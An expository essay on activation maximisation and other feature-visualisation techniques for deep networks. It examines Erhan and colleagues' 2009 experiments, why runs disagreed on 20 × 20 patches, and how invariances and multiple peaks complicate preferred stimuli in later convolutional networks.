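# Whether visualisation techniques for deep networks scale to large natural images and convolutional architectures

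## Units, preferred stimuli and convolutional networks

Researchers use feature visualisation techniques to work out what the parts of an artificial neural network respond to. They pick one part of a network that processes images and compute an image that makes that part respond strongly. The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and one cell fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus, and *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) applies the term to artificial networks.

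A computer can work out the preferred stimulus of a unit in an artificial network from the network itself, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess which images to try. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, did this for networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny patches of photographs, and found that the method broke down when the patches grew from 12 × 12 to 20 × 20 pixels. They doubted that it would work on larger images, but thought that convolutional networks (explained below) would probably produce good pictures again. Seventeen years of work on much larger networks now bears on both predictions.

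### Layers, units and activations

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. The total, called the unit's activation, usually goes through a fixed function called a non-linearity before it reaches the next layer. Examples are the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights and biases are fixed after training, so a unit at any depth is a function h(x) that turns an image x into a single number.

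Nguyen and colleagues use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. Some authors use "activation" to mean the output of the non-linearity, while Erhan and colleagues use it to mean the total input. For a sigmoid, both definitions give the same best image because the function always increases. But the choice affects how easily a computer can find that image, because a sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends and its gradient there provides little guidance for the search.

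A first-layer unit has one weight for each pixel value it receives, so its weights can be displayed as a picture in the same grid as the pixels. AlexNet, a well-known network for classifying photographs, has 96 sets of weights, called filters, in its first layer, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. First-layer filters tend to look like edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) claims that they always do, whatever the architecture or training data. That claim is too strong, because one of the networks that Erhan and colleagues trained on photographic patches had first-layer filters without the usual edge-like look. Its second layer still contained edge and grating patterns, so someone who had looked only at the first layer would have wrongly dismissed the network.

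Second-layer weights are harder to interpret because they apply to the outputs of the first layer rather than to pixels. Fleuret's course notes, *Looking at parameters*, show second-layer filters from LeNet, a small network that reads digits. Each filter consists of 32 grids of 5 × 5 weights, one for each first-layer filter. A bright square in the seventeenth grid means that the unit's activation rises with the output of the seventeenth first-layer filter at that position, which is informative only to a reader who already knows what that filter detects. The problem gets worse with each further layer.

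Without non-linearities, one could fix this by multiplying the weights of successive layers together and displaying the product, since a chain of linear layers is equivalent to a single one. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) do roughly this in *Visualizing Weights*, ignoring the non-linearities or replacing them with linear approximations, and often get useful results. They also show that the method fails for some units in InceptionV1, the network they study, that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture on the left can either raise or lower such a unit's activation, depending on what is on the right, and the two effects cancel in the multiplied weights. The resulting picture wrongly suggests that texture has no influence on the unit.

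### Activation maximisation

Erhan and colleagues took another route: leave the weights alone and look for the image that gives the largest activation. In symbols, they sought

x* = argmax h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where "argmax" means the x for which h(x) is largest. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number, which they set to the average norm of the images in the dataset. The image x* is the unit's preferred stimulus, and the name for computing it is activation maximisation. Without some limit the problem may have no answer. If an image gives a first-layer unit a positive weighted sum, doubling every pixel value doubles the sum, and nothing stops one from doubling again.

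For a first-layer unit the problem has an exact solution. Here h(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, b is the bias and w·x is the sum of each weight times its pixel. That sum also equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, with θ the angle between the two lists regarded as arrows in a space that has one dimension per pixel. The limit fixes ‖x‖ at ρ and training has fixed w and b, so only the angle is free. The activation is largest when cos θ = 1, which happens only when x points in exactly the same direction as w:

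x* = ρw / ‖w‖

For an image of two pixels, with weights 3 and 4, no bias, and ρ = 10, the formula gives pixel values of 6 and 8 and an activation of 50. Swapping the values to 8 and 6 lowers the activation to 48, and changing them to 10 and 0 lowers it to 30. The preferred stimulus of a first-layer unit is therefore its own filter, scaled to meet the limit. Displaying first-layer weights was already activation maximisation, and the new method extends the practice to units that have no filter in pixel space.

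For those deeper units no formula is available, and the computer has to search. It begins with a start, an initial image that is usually random noise. Erhan and colleagues drew each pixel independently from the range 0 to 1. The computer then calculates the gradient of the activation, which records for every pixel how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. It changes the image a little in that direction:

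x ← x + ε ∂h/∂x

with ε a small step size. In the 2009 version it next rescales the image so that its norm is ρ again, and it repeats the cycle until the activation has almost stopped rising. The same calculation, backpropagation, serves to train networks in the first place. In training, the images are given and the weights change; here the weights are frozen and the image changes.

For a first-layer unit, the gradient is w at every image, so every start leads to the same place, except one pointing exactly opposite to w, which random noise will never produce. For a second-layer unit, suppose that h(x) = v·sigmoid(Wx), where the rows of W are the first-layer filters and v holds the unit's own weights. Erhan and colleagues show that the gradient is a sum of the first-layer filters, each multiplied by its weight in v and by the slope of the sigmoid at the current image. Since the slopes depend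 on the image, the uphill direction changes as the search proceeds. The response may be multimodal, meaning that it has several separate peaks, and the peak a run reaches can depend on its start. When runs disagree, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or displaying them all.

A simpler way to find images that drive a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the few that activate the unit most. Nguyen and colleagues explain why this is not enough. If the top photograph shows a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch raised the activation, and the collection may not contain the most informative image at all. A computed image does not depend on the collection, though it has other problems.

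Activation maximisation has changed little since 2009. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Its search still starts from random noise and follows the gradient, with penalties on large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) considers the method less computationally demanding than testing every unit on a large set of photographs, but warns that hand-made rules for keeping the computed images natural may introduce biases from outside the network.

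### Convolutional networks

The networks in the 2009 experiments were fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer receives every number from the layer before. Such networks need a very large number of weights for large images. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a grey photograph of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, for which a single layer of 1,000 units needs a billion weights. The layer also has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, and a unit that has learned to detect a whisker in one corner does not help detect a whisker in another.

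A convolutional layer deals with both problems by connecting each unit to only a small patch of the previous layer and having units at different positions share the same weights. In effect, one filter slides across the image and produces an activation at each position. AlexNet's first layer needs 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 weights, or 34,848, and would need no more if the photographs were larger. All the units that apply one filter at different positions form a channel. LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010), in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, call the channel's grid of activations a feature map, and note that shifting the input shifts the map but otherwise leaves it unchanged. A filter in a deeper layer extends over several channels of the previous layer, which is why LeNet's second-layer filters are stacks of grids.

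The units of a channel differ only in position, so a researcher can maximise either a single unit or the whole channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert on the photograph classifier GoogLeNet, uses whole channels for most of its pictures.

Convolutional layers often have a pooling layer between them. It divides each feature map into small neighbourhoods and passes on the average or largest value from each. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a common form that keeps the largest value in every 2 × 2 block, which leaves a quarter as many numbers. Pooling lowers the map's resolution but makes its values change less when something in the image moves slightly.

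Small patches and pooling together determine a unit's receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect it. In the first layer this is just the patch under the filter. A unit in the next layer combines several first-layer units with neighbouring patches, so its receptive field is larger, and receptive fields keep growing with depth. In a fully connected network, even a first-layer unit's receptive field is the whole image. Pixels within a receptive field differ in how much they affect the unit. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that influence follows a bell curve and that the part with any real effect fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. In activation maximisation, pixels outside the receptive field have a gradient of zero, so the search cannot determine what to put there.

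### What "scaling" can mean

The largest images in the 2009 experiments were digits of 28 × 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers each. CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues use for most of their demonstrations, takes colour images of 227 × 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. A claim that a visualisation technique scales from one to the other could be about consistency, recognisability or accuracy. A technique is consistent if the search reaches the same image from every starting point, and its images are recognisable if a person can see what they depict. An image is accurate if it correctly describes what the unit responds to, so that a person who had studied it could predict the unit's response to a new photograph.

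An image can strongly activate a unit without being recognisable to people. Nguyen and colleagues ran activation maximisation on the CaffeNet unit for the class "bell pepper", with no added constraint on the image. The search reached a high activation and CaffeNet classified the result as a bell pepper, but the image was fine-grained noise that no person would take for one. Qin and colleagues report that images for the higher layers tend to become less interpretable as networks get deeper.

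Getting similar images from different starting points does not guarantee accuracy either. According to Nguyen and colleagues, different starts often converge on similar images, even though a single unit may respond strongly to quite distinct things. One face-detecting unit in CaffeNet, for example, responds to the faces of both people and lions. *Feature Visualization* describes a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. If every run for that unit produced a cat, the runs would agree but miss the cars. For such a unit, disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. Zeiler and Fergus similarly object in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that a single best image gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to the input that leave its response unchanged.

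A recognisable image can also mislead. One way to get realistic pictures is to restrict the search with a second model that has learned what photographs look like. *Feature Visualization* credits this approach with the most photorealistic results, but notes that it may then be unclear what came from the network under study and what from the model of photographs. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* treats a visualisation like a variable name in a computer program, as a label that is easier to remember than a number, and does not claim that it captures everything the unit does. Such a label can be useful even if it is far from accurate in the sense above.

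The 2009 predictions concern more than one property. At 20 × 20 pixels, the results were inconsistent because the search no longer settled on one image. Erhan and colleagues hoped to recover "good visualizations" with convolutional networks, but they did not define "good". Much of the later work has taken it to mean recognisable, which a reader can judge by eye, whereas checking accuracy takes a separate experiment.

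## The 2009 experiments on digits and small patches

When Erhan and colleagues wrote their report, researchers had only recently learned how to train fully connected networks with many layers. In 2006, Hinton and colleagues had found that it helps to train the layers one at a time on unlabelled images, then start ordinary training from the resulting weights. This first stage, called unsupervised pre-training, gives no unit a particular task, so it was unclear what the upper layers had learned. Researchers often published pictures of first-layer filters, but there was little comparable work on higher layers. Erhan and colleagues wanted a method that could picture a unit in any layer, needed little computation and worked for many types of network.

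### Models and training data

The 2009 experiments used two kinds of network, each with three hidden layers (the layers that come after the input). One was a deep belief network, a stack of simpler networks called restricted Boltzmann machines.

A restricted Boltzmann machine has one layer of units that hold the image and one layer of hidden units. Every image unit connects to every hidden unit, and there are no connections within a layer. Given an image, each hidden unit takes the value 1 with a probability equal to the sigmoid of its activation, and 0 otherwise. The same weights work in reverse, so a set of hidden values gives a probability for each pixel. Training adjusts the weights so that the machine tends to produce images like those in the dataset. To build the stack, Erhan and colleagues trained one machine on the images, froze its weights, trained another on its hidden values, and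 repeated the step for the third layer. The finished network can generate new images as well as process existing ones.

The other network was a stacked denoising auto-encoder. An auto-encoder has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of activations, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the image from that list. With enough units it could simply learn to copy its input, so the denoising version damages the image first. Erhan and colleagues used salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to black or white, because it seemed to suit photographs better than setting pixels to zero. Training reduces the difference between the decoder's output and the undamaged image, and the network can do well only by using the intact pixels to work out the damaged ones. The researchers stacked these auto-encoders one layer at a time, as they had the Boltzmann machines.

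The handwritten digits came from an extended version of MNIST, a standard dataset. A program randomly stretched and bent the originals to produce 2.5 million training images of 28 × 28 pixels. The photographic data were 100,000 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from whitened photographs. Whitening removes most of the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so smooth shading largely disappears and edges stand out.

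Most of the published pictures show networks trained without labels, so no unit in them had learned to signal a particular digit. Erhan and colleagues stopped there because they could not sample from a deep belief network after further training with labels. Labels still had an indirect effect, because the team chose settings such as the number of units per layer by how well the digit networks classified after a round of labelled training. They report, without pictures, that the runs also converged in networks trained with labels.

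### Three ways to picture a unit

The two-pixel example from the previous section shows how activation maximisation rescales the image after each step. The weights are 3 and 4, the norm is fixed at 10, and the search starts at pixel values of 10 and 0, where the activation is 30. With a step size of 1, adding the gradient gives 13 and 4. This raises the norm to 13.6, so rescaling to 10 gives about 9.6 and 2.9, and the activation is 40.4. Two more rounds bring it to 45.6 and then 48.0, and further rounds bring it closer to the maximum of 50.

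The experimenter has to choose two settings, the step size and when to stop. Erhan and colleagues found that one step size worked for all the units in a layer. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still describes the method in almost the same words, with the same two settings, but its formula omits the limit on the norm.

Rescaling fixes the norm of the whole image, but individual pixels can still take values that no real image contains, such as values darker than black. When Erhan and colleagues forced the pixels of the digit images to stay between 0 and 1, the results got worse. They argued that the restriction might be unnecessary because they were looking for something like a filter, which doesn't have to be a valid image. Many later researchers instead wanted pictures that look like photographs.

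Their second technique, sampling, shows what kinds of image the deep belief network generates when a chosen unit is on. It takes the Boltzmann machine that has the chosen unit in its upper layer, gives the other units random values and fixes, or "clamps", the chosen unit at 1. It then alternately draws new values for the lower layer given the upper one and for the upper layer given the lower one, keeping the clamped unit at 1. After every 100 rounds, it passes the current values down through the rest of the network to the pixels to produce one sample image. One can look at many such images or average them. The technique doesn't apply to auto-encoders, which have no comparable way to generate images, and it works well only if the process moves freely between different sorts of image.

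Bayes' rule connects sampling to activation maximisation. Writing h = 1 for "the unit is on", it gives

p(x | h = 1) ∝ p(h = 1 | x) p(x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the probability that image x turns the unit on, which always rises with the activation, so activation maximisation looks for the image that makes this factor largest. Sampling also depends on p(x), the probability of the image under the network's model of the data. It therefore favours images that both excite the unit and resemble the training set. Erhan and colleagues show that the two techniques agree in the extreme case where every sample is the same image: the average of the samples is then that image, and so is the preferred stimulus. They did not expect this to hold exactly in practice.

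Lee and colleagues published the third technique in 2008. It pictures a second-layer unit by multiplying each first-layer filter by the weight that connects it to the unit and adding up the results. Third-layer units are pictured the same way, using the second-layer pictures. Lee and colleagues kept only the filters with the largest weights, while Erhan and colleagues kept 100, a number they chose by eye. The technique involves no search, so the result doesn't depend on a starting point. But it ignores the remaining filters and the non-linearities between layers.

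This weighted sum is also close to a single step of activation maximisation. The gradient for a second-layer unit is the same kind of sum, except that each filter is multiplied by the slope of its sigmoid. If all the sigmoids are in their steep middle range, the slopes are roughly equal, and the gradient points in nearly the same direction as the weighted sum. Activation maximisation recalculates the slopes after every step, so it can account for sigmoids that flatten out as the image changes.

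### Results on digits and 12 × 12 patches

Erhan and colleagues ran activation maximisation from nine random starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest activation. For each layer, they show 36 units from the digit networks and 144 from the patch networks. For four third-layer units of each auto-encoder, they show the results from the different starts.

Most starting points led to roughly the same pattern and reached similar activations. The team called this very surprising. A third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the image and could have many peaks. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the units in these networks tended to have a single peak.

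The patterns were more complex in higher layers. Some third-layer units in the digit networks responded most strongly to patterns that looked like distorted digits. Among the patch networks, some second-layer units in the deep belief network responded most strongly to gratings, and some upper-layer units in the auto-encoder detected corners.

Some units also reminded Erhan and colleagues of complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to a bar or grating regardless of the exact position of its stripes. This resemblance is hard to reconcile with a single preferred stimulus. If a unit fully ignored the position of the stripes, runs from different starting points should produce gratings in different positions, all with the same activation. Similar activations are therefore weak evidence that two runs found the same image. Erhan and colleagues do not say whether the gratings differed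 in position for the units they had in mind.

Different starting points can lead to the same pattern even if that pattern excites the whole layer, so the team also tested whether each pattern was specific to its unit. They fed each unit's preferred stimulus to the network and recorded how strongly every unit responded. They arranged the responses in a matrix with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and rescaled the columns to correct for units that respond to almost everything. The largest values lay on the diagonal, which holds each unit's response to its own preferred stimulus. Most of the patterns were therefore specific to one unit, at least compared with the patterns computed for the others. However, the team did not include photographs or digits among the stimuli. A unit that responds to two unrelated things would still have a large value on the diagonal if activation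 maximisation had found only one of them.

Sampling gave less consistent results. For the photographic patches, all the samples for a given unit showed much the same pattern, but for digits they formed one or two groups, and the average of the samples looked like a digit or like two digits on top of each other. The samples for some units were thus multimodal even in the experiments that worked.

This result is compatible with the agreement between the nine starts because of the factor p(x) in Bayes' rule. Suppose a unit responds to a vertical stroke on the right of the image, which occurs in both 4s and 9s. Its activation may have a single peak, at an image of the stroke alone, but the samples would still fall into two groups because the network generates whole digits that contain the stroke. Erhan and colleagues noted this kind of difference between the samples, which looked like training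 examples, and the computed images, which looked more like parts of them. They thought the parts might describe the unit more accurately, because a sample also reflects all the other units that are on at the time.

They compared all three techniques on second-layer units of the deep belief network. Activation maximisation gave the sharpest pictures, and the weighted sums seemed to contain only pieces of the patterns it found. But they judged the pictures by eye and acknowledged that they had no objective measure. In the previous section's terms, they had evidence of consistency and some evidence of recognisability, but they had not tested whether the pictures could predict a unit's response to new images.

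### What nine starts can show

Nine agreeing runs do not prove that a unit has a single peak. Suppose that it has a second peak, and that a fraction p of all random starts lead there. A single run misses this peak with probability 1 − p, so nine independent runs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)⁹

Nine runs have a 39% chance of missing a peak that a tenth of starts reach, and a 13% chance of missing one that a fifth reach. The chance falls below 5% only when more than about 28% of starts lead to the peak. Nine runs are therefore likely to find rival peaks that many starts reach, but can easily miss those that few reach. A 95% chance of finding a peak requires 29 runs if a tenth of starts reach it, and 299 if one in a hundred do.

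The evidence is somewhat stronger for units in general than for any single unit. If all four auto-encoder units displayed for one dataset had a second peak with p = 0.1, the chance of missing all four peaks would be only about 2%. However, Erhan and colleagues say that *most* starts gave roughly the same pattern. Some runs evidently ended elsewhere, and they do not report how many or what patterns those runs produced.

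The fraction p also depends on how one draws the starting images, and these were less varied than they may seem. Every pixel was a random number between 0 and 1, so no pixel was negative and every image had an average brightness of about one half. As vectors in pixel space, two such images are typically about 41° apart, whereas two completely random directions would be close to 90° apart. Rescaling the images does not change these angles. All nine runs therefore began in the same part of the space and could easily miss even a large peak on the far side. This matters most for the whitened patches, whose pixel values can be positive or negative.

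Zeiler and Fergus claim in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that the 2009 method needs careful initialisation. This does not fit the results for digits and 12 × 12 patches, where starting from ordinary noise was enough to get a repeatable picture, but it better describes the results for larger patches.

### The failure at 20 × 20 pixels

Erhan and colleagues tried activation maximisation on patches of 20 × 20 pixels and found that it "does not converge to a single global minimum". They were maximising, so "minimum" here means a maximum. They describe this failure in one paragraph near the end of their report, without a figure, a count or an example image.

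The phrase probably means that different runs settled on different images, rather than that any single run failed to settle. With the norm fixed, the activation has an upper limit, and sufficiently small uphill steps keep raising it until it levels off, which was also the experimenters' signal to stop.

Erhan and colleagues do not say how different the patterns from separate runs were. The runs for a unit might have found two patterns or nine, and these might have been unrelated or the same grating shifted by a pixel. The team also does not say how many units or starts they tried, or whether the disagreement occurred in both kinds of network. These details matter because disagreement between runs need not be a failure. One of the team's suggestions was to display every peak, which would work well for two patterns but badly for dozens.

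Changing the patch size also meant training new networks, since a fully connected network accepts images of only one size. The 20 × 20 networks may have had different numbers of units, or they may have learned less well. Erhan and colleagues report no reconstruction error for them, so one cannot rule out that poor training contributed to the result.

Sampling also failed. With a unit clamped to 1, the samples now had many separate peaks, and their average was no longer meaningful. For example, if half the samples show a light bar on a dark background and the other half show the reverse, the average is plain grey, although every sample is clear. Erhan and colleagues criticise the average but do not say that the individual samples were unreadable. Still, sampling does not use gradients, so its failure makes it less likely that the gradient search was the only problem. They do not mention how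 the weighted sums of filters looked at this size.

The team blamed the complexity of the input distribution, meaning the variety of images in the training data. They suggested that the techniques might have worked only because digits and 12 × 12 patches are relatively simple to model. They did not test this conjecture, for example by varying the complexity of the images while keeping their size fixed.

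A comparison between the datasets gives the conjecture some support. The techniques worked on digit images, which have 784 pixels, but failed on 20 × 20 patches, which have only 400, so the number of pixels alone cannot explain the failure. Digits on a plain background are much more alike than patches of photographs, and a 20 × 20 patch has room for more combinations of edges and textures than a 12 × 12 patch. But the explanation is more direct for sampling than for activation maximisation, because the distribution of images enters the sampling formula as p(x) and can affect activation maximisation only through the network's learned weights.

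Erhan and colleagues concluded from this that it was "perhaps unrealistic" to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grew larger. They had little evidence for this prediction, since they had tried only two sizes of photographic patch, both tiny.

They hoped that convolutional networks would make good visualisations possible again, even with large images. They did not explain why convolution should help, but they cited three recent studies of convolutional versions of deep networks. In one of these, Lee and colleagues (2009) had used an extended version of their weighted sums to visualise third-layer units. This was a reason for optimism, although it did not involve activation maximisation.

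Another of the studies came from the same laboratory in Montréal, and the thesis *Training Deep Convolutional Architectures for Vision* (Desjardins, 2009) includes an article on the same work. Desjardins found that convolutional Boltzmann machines assigned a higher probability to images than ordinary ones trained on small patches. This is evidence that convolution gives better models of images, which is relevant if complexity caused the failure. But the thesis's list of figures includes no pictures of what most strongly activates individual units, so the thesis provides little direct support for the hope about visualisation.

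### The promised follow-up

At the end of the report, Erhan and colleagues said they would extend the experiments to convolutional networks and higher-resolution photographs. There is little sign that they did. Their next journal paper, *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010), addressed a different question.

Their later work on visualisation turned to invariances. In *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, a talk he gave as a PhD student, Erhan described new tools for displaying a unit's "invariance manifold", the set of images related by changes that leave its activation high. He called this work in progress. His doctoral thesis (Erhan, 2011) has the same title, and the last of its three articles is about visualising what deeper layers represent and which changes they ignore. He does not mention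 convolutional networks in either abstract, so if the group ran the promised experiments, he did not highlight the results there.

Other researchers applied the method to convolutional networks. A Stanford web page, *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, cites the 2009 report and shows preferred stimuli for units in tiled convolutional networks, a variant in which only some units at different positions share weights. Next to each preferred stimulus, it shows changes to the stimulus that barely affect the unit's response.

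Tsai and Cox (2016), in *Characterizing Visual Representations within Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a measurement. They kept the 2009 rule that every image must have the average norm of the dataset, and computed a preferred stimulus for each unit in small networks with one or two convolutional layers. They then searched the images at a fixed angle from that stimulus for the one with the highest activation. For a unit that only computes a weighted sum, with no bias, the activation at an angle δ is always cos δ times the maximum, so at 54° it has dropped to 59%. A unit that stays above this curve tolerates some change in the image. In the one-layer networks, the tolerated changes were mostly shifts in the position of stripes, as with complex cells. In the two-layer networks, the tolerated changes included elaborate changes of shape.

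Tsai and Cox name the fixed angle as one of the main differences between their search and a 2010 work by Erhan and colleagues. Their experiment provides little evidence on whether searches from different starting points reach the same result in convolutional networks, because they ran each search for an individual unit only twice and kept the better result.

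## Why one preferred stimulus becomes many

When runs on 20 × 20 patches stopped giving the same result, Erhan and colleagues attributed this to the complexity of the training images. Whether that explanation holds depends on what gives a unit's activation one peak or several. The activation can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each point is a possible image. Activation maximisation moves uphill from its starting point, and the fixed norm ρ keeps it on the surface of a sphere in pixel space.

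### When the landscape has one peak

For a second-layer unit, h(x) = v·sigmoid(Wx), the gradient is a weighted sum of the first-layer filters. Let wⱼ be the filter of first-layer unit j, vⱼ its weight in v, aⱼ = wⱼ·x its activation, and s the sigmoid. The chain rule then gives

∂h/∂x = Σ vⱼ s(aⱼ)(1 − s(aⱼ)) wⱼ

The factor s(a)(1 − s(a)) is the slope of the sigmoid, which is 1/4 at a = 0. It drops to 79% of that value at a = ±1, 42% at ±2 and 7% at ±4, where the unit is nearly saturated, so its output hardly changes with a.

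Erhan and colleagues used this gradient to link activation maximisation to the weighted sums of filters. A further consequence follows from their formula, though they did not draw it. Near a = 0 the sigmoid is almost a straight line, s(a) ≈ 1/2 + a/4, and therefore

h(x) ≈ ½ Σ vⱼ + ¼ (Σ vⱼwⱼ)·x

This is the formula for a first-layer unit with the filter Σ vⱼwⱼ. Such a unit has exactly one peak on the sphere, and a slight curve in the sigmoids does not add another. The nine starts in 2009 may therefore have agreed only because the first-layer units stayed in their middle range.

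One of the 2009 results counts against this reading. If the second-layer units had been almost linear, their preferred stimuli would have closely resembled the weighted sums of filters, but the sums seemed to contain only pieces of those stimuli. The sums included only 100 filters, which could explain part of the difference. Erhan and colleagues did not report how saturated the units were.

Saturation can create a second peak, but it doesn't have to. Suppose two orthogonal filters have norm 1 and weight 1, and ρ = 10. Without biases, the activation has only one peak, of almost 2, at an equal mix of the two filters, even though both sigmoids are nearly flat there. If each first-layer unit has a bias of −8, it switches on only for a close match. Either filter alone then gives an activation of 0.88, while the equal mix gives only 0.57, so there are two peaks with a valley between them.

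The valley exists only because the norm is fixed. Without that limit, one could start with the first filter at full strength, gradually bring the second up to full strength, and then fade out the first. The activation would rise to 1.76 and never fall below 0.88. In *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) proved a similar but general result for networks with a strictly increasing non-linearity, linearly independent filters, and one hidden layer that has no more units than the image has pixels. In such a network, the images assigned to any one class form a connected region, so a continuous path inside the region joins any two of them.

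The theorem implies that the images that push a second-layer unit above any given activation also form one connected region. But the path between two such images may pass through images of any norm, so the theorem does not rule out separate peaks on the sphere. Erhan and colleagues needed to constrain the norm to make the problem solvable, and that constraint can itself split one region of high activation into several.

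The theorem does not explain the failure at 20 × 20 either. A larger patch allows a first layer of up to 400 units instead of 144, which makes the condition easier to meet. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein require deeper networks to have a non-linearity whose output can take any value, which excludes the sigmoid and the rectifier.

Patch size could still matter because it affects the norm. At the same contrast, an image's norm grows with the square root of its pixel count, so the average norm is 5/3 as large for 20 × 20 patches as for 12 × 12 patches. Unless training produces correspondingly smaller weights, the search pushes the first-layer units further towards saturation. Erhan and colleagues published no weights or activations that would show whether this happened.

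### A unit that responds to any of several patterns

Some units respond to whichever of several patterns is present. A simple model is

h(x) = max(w₁·x, …, wₖ·x)

where the k filters have norm 1 and are at right angles to one another. They could be the same short edge at k positions that do not overlap. Each filter, scaled to norm ρ, is a peak with activation ρ, so the unit has k equally good preferred stimuli.

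The gradient at any image is the filter that best matches that image. Each step strengthens the match, so a run always ends at the filter that best matched its starting image. If the unit has only two filters and each starting image is equally likely to match either one best, the chance that nine runs all end at the same filter is 1 in 256.

One of the 2009 suggestions for runs that disagree was to average their results. For this unit, the average of all k peaks has norm ρ/√k. Rescaling it to norm ρ gives an image that matches every filter equally, with an activation of ρ/√k. No other mixture of the filters with positive or zero amounts does worse, because in any other mixture at least one filter has a larger share. Displaying every peak avoids this problem but takes many runs:

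| Number of filters, k | Activation of the rescaled average, relative to a peak | Average number of runs needed to find every peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 3 |
| 4 | 50% | 8 |
| 10 | 32% | 29 |
| 100 | 10% | 519 |

These figures assume that every peak is equally easy to reach. If some are harder to reach than others, finding them all takes longer.

### A unit that ignores phase

A simple model of a complex cell, which responds to a grating wherever its stripes fall, is

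h(x) = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)²

where w₁ and w₂ are gratings with the same stripes, shifted by a quarter of a cycle relative to each other. Both have norm 1 and they are at right angles. The activation reaches its maximum, ρ², at every image of the form

x = ρ(cos φ · w₁ + sin φ · w₂)

Changing the angle φ shifts the stripes and changes nothing else. The preferred stimuli therefore form a complete circle, and the response does not drop anywhere along it.

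The gradient is 2(w₁·x)w₁ + 2(w₂·x)w₂, which strengthens both gratings in proportion to how much of each the image already contains. It never changes φ, so each run keeps the phase of its random start.

The average over the whole circle is a blank image, because each grating cancels its opposite. The average of nine runs is typically a faint grating with a norm of about ρ/3, and rescaling it gives another preferred stimulus. The result looks like a good answer but doesn't show that the unit responds equally to all phases.

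The same reasoning applies to any invariance. If a change to an image, such as a shift or a mirror reflection, alters neither its norm nor the unit's activation, then applying it to a preferred stimulus gives another preferred stimulus. The unit can have a single preferred stimulus only if the change leaves that image unchanged. For example, a unit whose activation is unaffected by left-right reflection has either a symmetrical preferred stimulus or a mirror-image pair. Units in higher layers tend to be more useful for recognising objects if their activations don't depend on position, lighting and viewpoint, so we should expect them to have many preferred stimuli.

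Most real units are only roughly invariant, so one point on the circle may activate the unit slightly more than the rest. A long enough search would find it, but Erhan and colleagues stopped each run once the activation was barely rising. Because activation changes so little along the circle, runs can stop in quite different places.

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, found a similar ring of images for a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex that responded most to a reddish-pink round object. They traced a loop around this preferred image, made up of images that all gave 80% of the maximum response. Going round the loop changed the object's hue but kept its shape about the same. Many of the other loops they traced, for this and other brain areas, involved changes that were hard to put into words, so a unit's invariances need not match any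 category that people would think to test.

### Pixel count and complexity

The results on digits show that the number of pixels alone cannot explain the 2009 failure. However, digit images vary less than their pixel count suggests, because pixels near the border are almost always black and neighbouring pixels within a stroke usually have similar values. Whitening removes most such regularities from photographic patches, so a 20 × 20 patch varies in most of its 400 dimensions, whereas the digits may vary in fewer. The number of dimensions in which the images vary could therefore still explain the failure.

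Erhan and colleagues blamed complex training images, which can affect activation maximisation only if they lead the network to learn weights that give its units more peaks. This could happen if, for example, a unit learns to respond to a pattern at any position. An 8 × 8 pixel pattern fits into a 12 × 12 patch at 25 positions and into a 20 × 20 patch at 169, so the larger patch would give such a unit almost seven times as many preferred stimuli. MNIST images are larger than either patch, but their digits are roughly centred, so a network trained on them benefits less from learning this invariance.

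This account fits all three results, but it is a conjecture. If it is right, the runs at 20 × 20 should have produced shifted copies of the same pattern, but Erhan and colleagues published no pictures from those runs. To separate size from complexity, one could enlarge 12 × 12 patches to 20 × 20 by interpolation, which adds pixels but no new content, and train a network on them. If the runs still agreed, that would support the complexity explanation; otherwise, image size itself would be the more likely cause.

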